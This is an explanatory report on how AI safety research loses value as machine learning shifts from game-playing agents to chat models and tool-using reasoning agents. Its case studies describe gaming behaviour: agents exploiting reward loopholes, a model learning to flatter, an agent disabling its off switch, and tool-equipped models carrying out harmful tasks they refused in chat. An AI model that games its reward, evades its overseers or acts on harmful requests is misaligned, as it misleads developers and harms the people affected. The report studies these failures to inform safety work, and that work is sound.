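# How fast AI safety research becomes obsolete when machine learning changes, and what that does to logarithmic returns

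## What does it mean for AI safety research to become obsolete?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends this broad definition against the common description of the field's goal as averting catastrophe from future systems, and against some researchers' view that the field is a branch of safety engineering. Obsolescence is a worry for research aimed at future systems because nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet. Researchers study current systems instead and hope that the results will carry over, but some results do not when the next generation works differently. A piece of safety research is obsolete once it no longer helps anyone make present or coming systems safer, even if it was sound and used to be useful.

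### Three paradigms in ten years

In this report, a paradigm is the dominant kind of AI system at a given time, together with the techniques for building it. This technological notion is weaker than the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's, in which scientists before and after a shift may lack even a common standard for comparing their theories. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience, has had three paradigms since the mid-2010s, though the boundaries between them are blurred.

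Until about 2020 the leading systems were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward in an environment such as a game. The best-known, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this period the era of simulation, because the agents were trained in simulators with a clear reward signal. They mastered Atari games, poker and StarCraft II, but not open-ended problems where nobody can specify the reward precisely.

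Pretrained language models then took the lead. Developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing to predict text, then adjust it to follow instructions. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* dates the start of this second period, which Silver and Sutton call the "era of human data", to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

Since late 2024 the dominant systems have been reasoning agents, which are language models further trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering and to act through tools. An early example, OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, uses a computer through the same interface a person does. Silver and Sutton's own third era, the "era of experience", is more ambitious. Its agents would learn over months or years from long streams of their own activity, with rewards that come from the world instead of from human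 raters. The reasoning agents of 2025 fit only part of this description.

### What kind of system, and how people build it

The word "paradigm" covers two things that can change separately, which *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) calls artefacts and techniques. An artefact is a broad conception of what an AI system is, such as an autonomous agent, a conversational assistant or a swarm of drones. A technique is a method or algorithm for building one, such as deep learning or reinforcement learning. Some hazards come only from a particular pairing of the two. For example, a classifier that sorts medical scans is hard to interpret if it uses a deep neural network, but much easier if it uses a simple decision tree whose conditions a person can read.

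Their paper came out in the same year as GPT-3, so they did not apply the distinction to the later paradigms, but it fits them well. AlphaGo was an agent. A chat model is what they call a "dialoguer", a system that converses with someone in order to explain, inform or persuade. Reasoning agents are agents again, this time with a language model inside. Agents lost prominence as an artefact and then regained it, while the techniques accumulated. A safety problem that applies to agents in general, such as how an agent responds to its own off switch, could therefore become less pressing after 2020 and pressing again in 2025 without anyone having solved it in between.

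Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also tried to measure how closely safety research follows the dominant systems. They took about 111,000 documents from AI Topics, an archive that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence maintains, and used keywords to chart which techniques and artefacts were prominent between 1970 and 2017. They then did the same for the roughly 21,000 documents that touch on safety. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the logic-based approach behind expert systems, peaked in the mid-1980s in the literature as a whole and in the early 1990s in the safety literature. Agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety work a few years later. They estimated that safety research lagged by about five years.

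The five-year figure is rough, because keyword matching is crude and only about 1,500 of the safety documents were research papers, a small sample for dating peaks across nearly five decades. Even so, five years is longer than the recent gaps between paradigms. GPT-3 came four years after AlphaGo's victory, and the first reasoning models came about four years after GPT-3. If safety research still ran five years behind, much of it would appear after the paradigm it studied was no longer dominant. The delay has probably shrunk since 2017, because AI companies now employ safety researchers who study new models before release, but a shorter delay doesn't make the results last longer.

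### Horses and cars

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier argued that a change of technology could make safety work entirely obsolete, using the history of transport as an analogy. New York had more than a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s, and their manure fouled the streets and attracted flies that helped spread typhoid. Growing cities depended on horses, so the sensible response seemed to be better waste removal, and businesses cleared paths for pedestrians, hauled away manure and turned carcasses into glue and fertiliser. Then electric trolleys and motor vehicles replaced the horses, and the waste problem disappeared. Cars brought new dangers, including exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which Gauthier thought nobody in the age of the horse could have foreseen.

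On this account, research can become obsolete in two ways. The problem may disappear, as horse manure in the streets did when cars replaced horses. Or the problem may remain while its solution stops working. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but the measures against a bolting horse are very different from airbags and stop lights.

Gauthier questioned work on problems such as how to specify rewards or prevent unwanted side effects, which researchers were studying in the reinforcement-learning systems of the time to prepare for far more powerful ones. He pointed out that specifying rewards matters only if the powerful systems also learn from reward in much the same way, and he listed nine features of current machine learning that might not last. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* recounts a session at a London conference where Jan Leike and a co-host, who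 held the view Gauthier was questioning, used his argument to examine their own approach, which concentrates on problems that they expect in advanced AI and can already study in current systems.

Several people who read Gauthier's draft replied that safety research might transfer from one paradigm to the next. He granted this for the most philosophical work and doubted it for the rest. However, his analogy of cars replacing horses biases the answer toward obsolescence, because successive AI paradigms have much more in common than a horse and a car do. All three paradigms use neural networks, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out that reinforcement learning underlies both AlphaGo and the newer reasoning models. A fairer comparison may be the change from steam to diesel locomotives, which eliminated the work of boiler inspectors but not that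 of signalmen. How much safety research resembles boiler inspection is an empirical question.

Research that makes today's systems safer is useful even if nobody needs it in ten years. Becoming obsolete counts against it only to the extent that people valued it for making later systems safer.

### Four layers of safety knowledge

A line of research can be partly obsolete, so it helps to separate its problem statement, concepts, methods and measurements. In the off-switch example, the problem statement is that a system pursuing a goal may have reason to stop people from turning it off. One concept is interruptibility, the property of a learning system that neither resists nor seeks interruption. A method would be a change to the learning algorithm that gives a reinforcement-learning agent this property. A measurement could be how often the agent disables a switch placed in a small simulated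 grid.

These layers can become obsolete at different times. If developers abandon the learning algorithm, the method becomes obsolete immediately. The simulated grid will still run, but its results reveal little about a system that reads and writes text. The concept may need a new definition, while the problem statement remains relevant for as long as people build systems that pursue goals. This suggests that problem statements last the longest and measurements the shortest, but that is only a guess, and the manure example shows that problem statements can become obsolete too.

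A research problem can seem to disappear when the term for it changes. Machine-learning researchers speak of "distributional shift" when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training, whereas specialists in knowledge representation speak of "belief revision". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues count both as the same type of problem, in which a system has to adapt or generalise to a new context. Anyone who searched only for the old term would conclude that the problem had died out. A problem can also seem to depend on a technique that it doesn't require. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sample of papers from 2010 to 2018, "scalable supervision", the problem of overseeing a system without checking everything it does, appeared only in connection with reinforcement learning. The problem can arise without that technique, so a reader who assumed otherwise would wrongly expect it to disappear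 if researchers stopped using reinforcement learning.

Research can also fall out of use while it is still good, in which case it is forgotten rather than obsolete. Silver and Sutton give an example from AI in general: when language models became dominant, developers largely discarded the methods by which agents had learned from their own experience. Human raters now judged the answers, so developers could do without value functions, which are a machine's own estimates of future reward, and knowledge from human text reduced the need for exploration. Silver and Sutton believe the field discarded too much and expect the old ideas to return. They are not neutral, since Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo and Sutton devised several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. But part of their prediction had come true by the time they wrote, because developers were using reinforcement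 learning to make language models reason. The return of value functions and long-term planning was still a forecast.

Absorption is a separate case, in which a better method replaces earlier work but still uses part of it. Nobody who wants a strong Go program would now run the 2016 version of AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without any human games and also mastered chess and shogi, but it kept AlphaGo's combination of neural networks with a search through possible moves.

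People stop citing a paper when later work absorbs its results, when they forget it, or when it becomes obsolete. Absorbed results are still used, and forgotten ones can be recovered by rereading the paper or, at worst, by rediscovering them. Only obsolescence reduces the amount of useful knowledge, so a fall in citations does not by itself measure obsolescence.

### Putting a rate on the loss

Economists who study research and development (R&D) have a standard way to express such losses. They treat past research as a stock of capital that shrinks unless someone adds to it. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) report that almost all the studies in their survey build this stock in the same manner: take last year's stock, remove a fixed fraction, and add this year's research. With K for the stock, E for the year's effort and d for the fraction removed,

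Kₜ = (1 − d)Kₜ₋₁ + Eₜ.

For AI safety, the knowledge stock K is the sum of past research effort, with each unit weighted by how useful it still is. Cumulative effort is the same sum with every unit at full weight. If research loses value continuously at a depreciation rate of δ per year, work that is s years old has weight e^(−δs). The half-life, the time in which work loses half its value, is ln 2 / δ.

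Suppose δ = 0.15. After one year a piece of work has weight e^(−0.15) = 0.86, so it has lost about 14% of its value. It has lost half after 0.693 / 0.15 = 4.6 years, and after ten years 22% is left. The economists' yearly version with d = 0.15 is slightly faster, equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.163 and a half-life of 4.3 years.

The 15% rate is a convention from studies of business R&D, not an estimate for AI safety. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, 2007) explains that most researchers use it because the economist Zvi Griliches had settled on it, and calls finding the right rate "difficult if not impossible". Those studies also measure only how fast a firm's own returns from its past research decline. When a competitor learns a firm's secret, the firm loses money but the knowledge works as well as before. Hall's *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem* also gives a broader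 definition, the extent to which knowledge no longer produces useful output, and this is the definition that suits safety research.

If a field puts in 100 researcher-years of work every year for ten years, its cumulative effort is 1,000 researcher-years, but at δ = 0.15 its knowledge stock is only about 518. Anyone who judges the field by its cumulative effort will think it has nearly twice as much useful knowledge as it does. If each doubling of useful effort adds about the same amount of progress, they will also underestimate, by nearly half, how much another year of work would add.

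## Which safety research on reinforcement-learning agents was still useful for language models?

Before 2020, most experiments on the safety of future AI used reinforcement-learning agents in video games, robot simulators and small grids. Four lines of that work are documented well enough to follow into the period of language models: learning from human preferences, avoiding side effects, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. They provide a first test of the guess that problem statements and concepts outlast methods, which in turn outlast benchmarks.

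### Learning from human preferences

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number for the agent to maximise. This rule is easy to write for Go but very hard to write for cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives other than the ones people have in mind. The researchers wanted people to teach an agent by judging its behaviour, but an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can practically watch. They therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and supply the reward in the person's place.

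Training runs in a loop. The agent acts, and the software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and training adjusts it so that the clips people choose get higher total scores. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

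exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

When two clips have equal total predicted reward, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other. After the person chooses, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour and therefore new clips.

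Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks, where agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which needed about 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the true reward, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. They also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

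When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward model, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

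The method reached language models by way of text summarisation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike worked on both this project and the 2017 one. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the team trained a reward model on such pairs with the same loss as in 2017, except that r₁ and r₂ are now scores for whole answers instead of sums over a clip. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

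Ouyang and colleagues stopped the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model by subtracting a penalty when its word probabilities drifted from those of the model that imitated the contractors. This is a different way to deal with the Pong problem. Most of their comparisons used outputs from that earlier model, so the penalty keeps the new model's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

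When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but was no less biased on the team's tests. The drop in invented facts is better evidence of a gain in safety than the preference rates, which measure how well the answers pleased one group of people, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

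By 2026 developers no longer relied on a reward model for every kind of training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) mentions methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It also says that developers train reasoning models mainly on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding. This presumably leaves human comparisons most useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

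### Side effects

An agent pursuing one objective may damage things not covered by that objective. If a robot's only task is to carry a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty for unnecessary changes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test for side effects in a suite that covers eight safety problems. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want, including safety. In the side-effects grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every move, but a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be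 moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it back. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the longer route scores 43 on both measures, while the shorter one has a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time. Both learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden function wherever the two differed.

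Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to penalise an agent for the options it destroys. After each move, their method compares the agent's current state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on that move. It then counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. In the simplest version,

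penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(B(s) − C(s), 0).

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. B(s) is 1 if the agent could reach state s from the baseline and 0 if it could not. C(s) is defined the same way, but starting from the agent's current state. The agent maximises its reward minus β times this penalty, so a higher β makes it more cautious.

In a grid two cells high and three cells wide, the agent starts at the bottom left and the goal is at the bottom right. Between them stands a vase that breaks if the agent steps on it. The agent can be in any of the other five cells while the vase is whole, and in any of the six once it is broken, which makes 11 possible states, all reachable from the start. (This assumes that reaching the goal doesn't end the episode.) If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 5/11,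 or about 0.45. The penalty is zero if it goes around through the top row, because it can still reach every state.

The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per move, so the direct route scores 48 in two moves and the detour scores 46 in four. At β = 3, a penalty of 1.4 lowers the direct route's score to 46.6, which is still higher than the detour's. At β = 10, the direct route scores only 43.5, so the agent goes around the vase. It switches to the detour at β = 4.4, without anyone having to specify that vases matter.

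The choice of baseline matters. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent whose baseline is the starting state has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, for example by taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each move with doing nothing for that one move avoids both problems. In the grid with the box, agents took the unsafe route when they had no penalty or a cruder penalty that treats all irreversible changes as equally bad, while agents with the relative reachability penalty behaved near-optimally.

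A second method, attainable utility preservation, measures damage in terms of goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave an agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. This would explain why even randomly generated auxiliary functions worked, and why five of them were enough in the grid with the box. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. The basic version still failed a test with an off switch, because it looked only one move ahead and the shutdown came later.

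Neither method had an obvious use in a chat model. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they could not compute exact relative reachability in anything more complex than a gridworld, because it requires checking whether the agent can reach each state from every other state. A computer's file system alone has far too many states for that. The penalty would also have had nothing to measure in InstructGPT's training, because each episode ended after the model answered one prompt, so there was no lasting environment to damage.

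The idea became relevant again when language models began to act through tools. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system increases the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and reduces it after a good one, so that the rate of bad outcomes settles at a level the user has chosen. Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

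Their formula has the same form as Turner and colleagues', but the 2019 penalty measured changes in what the agent could do later, while the 2026 penalty measures changes in the overseers' opinions, which may not reflect side effects. Relying on opinions makes the method practical, but an agent could cause harm without a penalty if none of its overseers noticed.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, which many researchers now call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The best-known case comes from the video game CoastRunners. Clark and Amodei described it in 2016, and Leike and colleagues rebuilt it as a grid. In the grid version, a boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track, and it earns three points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over the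 same arrow, but this scores nothing on the hidden performance function, which measures progress around the track.

Researchers reported other cases in the same years. Turner and colleagues mention an agent that died on purpose in a video game because points were harder to get on the next level. In another of the 2017 grids, an agent that should water tomatoes can step into a bucket that makes every plant look watered. In 2020 Krakovna and others at DeepMind published an overview, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*. Çağatan and Zhao cite it as evidence that specification gaming occurs across many environments and algorithms, and they also link to a newer catalogue of examples.

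Language models trained on human preferences had a version of the same problem. Çağatan and Zhao explain that such a model often learns to exploit errors in the reward model and can score highly with incoherent or undesirable text. They count the flattery of some OpenAI chat models in 2025 as an example. Researchers had proposed learning a reward from people as one remedy for badly written reward functions, but models could game the learned reward too. Reasoning models later gamed their rewards in subtler ways.

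Çağatan and Zhao also converted the 2017 grids into text and gave them to language models. In one experiment, they trained models of up to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on the visible reward of the boat race. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit a loophole known from game-playing agents, moving back and forth over one arrow. Their visible reward reached about 22, but their hidden score was near zero. A different model that sailed proper laps earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures, so the gap between their visible reward and hidden score came from the training.

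Their tests without any training are harder to interpret, because the prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which suggests that much of its earlier failure was confusion about the task. Scores are even harder to interpret in the grid that tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. A short cut there crosses a tile that punishes the agent only if a supervisor is present. All four models took the short cut whether the supervisor was there or not. They got low hidden scores, even though Leike and colleagues had designed the grid to catch agents that change their behaviour when the supervisor leaves. In the off-switch grid, confusion raised a score instead. One model did excellently because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect.

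The boat race remained a meaningful test when researchers trained language models on it, but some of the other grids stopped being meaningful tests when researchers gave them to models without instructions or training.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns ten points and nothing else earns any, so the reward has no loophole. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent could still get through the level, but it would miss the coin and run on to the end.

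In a 2023 replication in *CoinRun*, an agent also learned the wrong goal, even after 200 million steps of training on 100,000 different levels, so lack of practice does not explain the failure. Running to the right earned exactly the same reward as seeking the coin in every level, and the agent therefore could not learn from its training which of the two its designers wanted.

More varied training helped. Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels, and the failure became less common as that share rose. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. That is surprisingly little variety, but the experimenters already knew to vary the coin's position.

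The same uncertainty exists for language models, because their training also fits more than one goal. With InstructGPT, the outcome was mostly good. More than 96% of its training prompts were in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code, which was rare in the data. It had apparently learned something closer to "follow the instruction" than to "follow English instructions of the usual kind". But a model might instead learn to give answers that merely look right to a rater, since in training those answers usually are right.

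Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from specification gaming in a language model trained on human ratings. If raters sometimes rewarded convincing mistakes, a model that makes them is gaming a faulty reward. If raters rewarded only correct answers and the model learned to please them anyway, it has misgeneralised. In the game CoinRun, the reward is a simple rule that anyone can check, but for a language model someone would have to review tens of thousands of human judgements to tell which had happened. Goal misgeneralisation is still a useful concept for thinking about what a model may have learned, but researchers can no longer demonstrate it as clearly as they could in a game.

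### Did problems outlast methods, and methods outlast benchmarks?

| Line of work | Problem | Concept | Method | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Still open | Reward model still in use | In use with changes, and more valuable than before | Human ratings of text replaced robots and Atari games |
| Side effects | Minor for chat models, important again for agents | Comparison with a cautious default still in use | Exact version impractical outside grids; adapted version in 2026 | In use again as text in 2026 |
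| Specification gaming | Still open | Gap between visible and hidden reward still in use | No general remedy | Boat race in use again as text in 2026 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Still open | Still useful but harder to apply | More varied training, if developers know what to vary | Specific to one video game |

The first half of the guess fits these cases. All four problems and their main concepts still apply to language models, but only preference learning kept its method largely intact. However, this comparison favors problem statements because they are more general. The question "How can an agent avoid unnecessary damage?" applies to any system that acts, while a formula that sums over all the states of a grid can easily become obsolete. Identifying a lasting problem may also be worth little without a solution. Knowing that agents exploit loopholes helps developers look for loopholes,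 but it doesn't close them.

The evidence does not support the claim that methods outlast benchmarks. Researchers in 2026 were still using the 2017 grids, including the one with the box, whereas the exact relative reachability method had never become practical for larger systems. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes five of the grids in text for an agent to explore, and adds versions of the same problems set in realistic tasks such as migrating a database. Benchmarks are easy to convert if their rules are simple enough to describe in words. Some of the grids have become too easy, though. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, all four models almost solved two of the nine environments without any training.

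Preference learning is the clearest example of a safety method that became more valuable when the paradigm changed. In 2017 it was used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and five years later to turn a text predictor into a model that people could use for everyday tasks. A constant depreciation rate cannot represent this increase, because the weight e^(−δs) starts at one and can only fall. The method probably survived because it requires little beyond pairs of outputs that a person can compare, and it works the same way on video clips and paragraphs. Exact relative reachability, by contrast, requires a complete list of states and a simulator of the environment. It also helped that some of the same people carried preference learning over to language models, and that companies had a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions.

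These four cases are a biased sample, because research that survived is easier to remember. They are also named after problems or methods that people still discuss, so the table was bound to show a lot of survival. A better sample would start from what researchers were proposing at the time, whether or not it lasted. The survey of possible solutions in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is one such list, and some of the work in it has fared much worse.

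In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied the off-switch problem and showed that agents trained with Q-learning, then a leading algorithm, are indifferent to interruptions of a certain kind, because the algorithm learns the value of the best action even when someone overrides the agent's choice. Policy-gradient algorithms don't have this property unless someone modifies them, and in some cases no simple modification is available. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a policy-gradient algorithm, so the Q-learning result, though still correct, did not apply to it.

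## Which safety research on chat models carried over to reasoning agents?

Developers build reasoning agents out of chat models, so safety research might survive this change better than it survived the last one. Both use the same kind of neural network, and both read and write text. But since late 2024 the leading models have also acted through tools, and their training has relied much more on rewards that a program can check. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may not refuse to carry it out with tools. This extra reinforcement learning also affects how far people can trust a model's written reasoning and its test scores.

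### Refusing to answer and refusing to act

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by showing them written examples and rewarding them for declining. If someone asks a chat model for help with a fraud, a refusal prevents any harm the answer would have done. An agent with an email account could carry out part of the fraud itself, so its actions matter more than its written reply.

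*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests whether refusal carries over from chat to agent tasks. Its 110 malicious tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and each requires two to eight simulated tools. The paper compares them with similar chat requests that a model can answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50% of the agent tasks. The gap was about seven points for each of three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% as an agent.

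Some of this gap might have come from differences in wording between the two sets of requests rather than from tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept AgentHarm's requests unchanged and varied only the instructions and tools around them. Refusal rates fell in all eight open-weight models tested, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, when the models had the relevant tools and an instruction to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation and under 10% as an agent, while Gemma-4-12B went from 93.5% to 78%. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Refusals fell once the tools were available, even if the instructions were to reply in ordinary conversation.

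Rodríguez and colleagues also looked at the activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes a request. The activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were available, but the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. So the models' ability to recognise harm had carried over, but recognising it led less reliably to refusal.

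The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so this was not a test of reasoning. AgentHarm hints that reasoning might narrow the gap. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told models to reason about their planned tool calls before acting, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 49% to 62% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85% to 93%. A general instruction to think step by step had little effect on either. But these were chat models prompted to reason, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

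*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five models on 384 matched sets of harmful requests. All five often made unsafe tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat. The comparison counts only those refused requests, so differences in how readily the models refuse cannot explain the result. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) changed how often this happened but did not eliminate it.

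The best evidence on the other side comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which reports training models only on written refusals, with no tool calls. Harmful tool use on 296 different requests then fell by about 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Training a model to refuse in chat can therefore also reduce its harmful tool use. But the result comes from one training run per model, and further runs were inconclusive, so a developer could not rely on it.

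Developers now train and test agents directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising harmful agent tasks and avoiding harmful actions, based on the company's own tests, which score a model's actions as well as its final reply. OpenAI's training also includes examples of good judgement in agentic settings, so the improvement probably owes more to these new examples than to refusals learned in chat carrying over. The general method of using examples and rewards to teach a model to decline has survived, but developers had to redo much of the training.

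### Interpretability, from image networks to linear probes

Interpretability researchers try to use a neural network's activations to work out what it is computing. They began with image-recognition networks, where some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have neurons like this too, so neither kind of network can be understood one neuron at a time.

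Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to solve it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a much larger number of features, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|.

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is how strongly latent i is active. The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when many latents are active. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers hoped each latent would correspond to one concept, such as deception, which they could look for inside a model. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues described the technique as effective for finding interpretable features and proposed a better version of it in *Improving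 Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

In 2025, several of the same people at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders worked well, they should help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, and compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful ones that looked innocent and harmless ones that looked harmful.

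The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage there, because a detector built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses every activation. A detector based on a single latent could not fit the training data. One based on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

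The autoencoders did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since a linear probe might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

To explain their change of direction, Smith and colleagues cited their own experiment and other groups' poor results with probing, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour. They gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later gave more reason for doubt. It tested sparse autoencoders on artificial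 data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

The shift from chat models to reasoning agents caused none of this. The DeepMind test used an ordinary chat model, Gemma 2, and a simpler technique beat sparse autoencoders on the kind of system they were meant for. The method was probably always worth less than people thought. On a chart of how much attention each technique receives, this correction would look the same as obsolescence, but the shift did not make the knowledge less valuable.

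Linear probes have lasted better. Researchers were using them on image networks in 2016, and they need only labelled examples and the network's activations, which are available in any neural network. Rodríguez and colleagues used a similar method in 2026. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and measured how far each new request's activations pointed in the resulting direction. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the methods it is investigating for its newest reasoning models. Smith and colleagues also planned to study models that reason at length. Such models are harder to interpret from activations alone, because an answer can depend on thousands of words the model wrote before it.

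### Reading a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and a person or another model can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and why it may not last.

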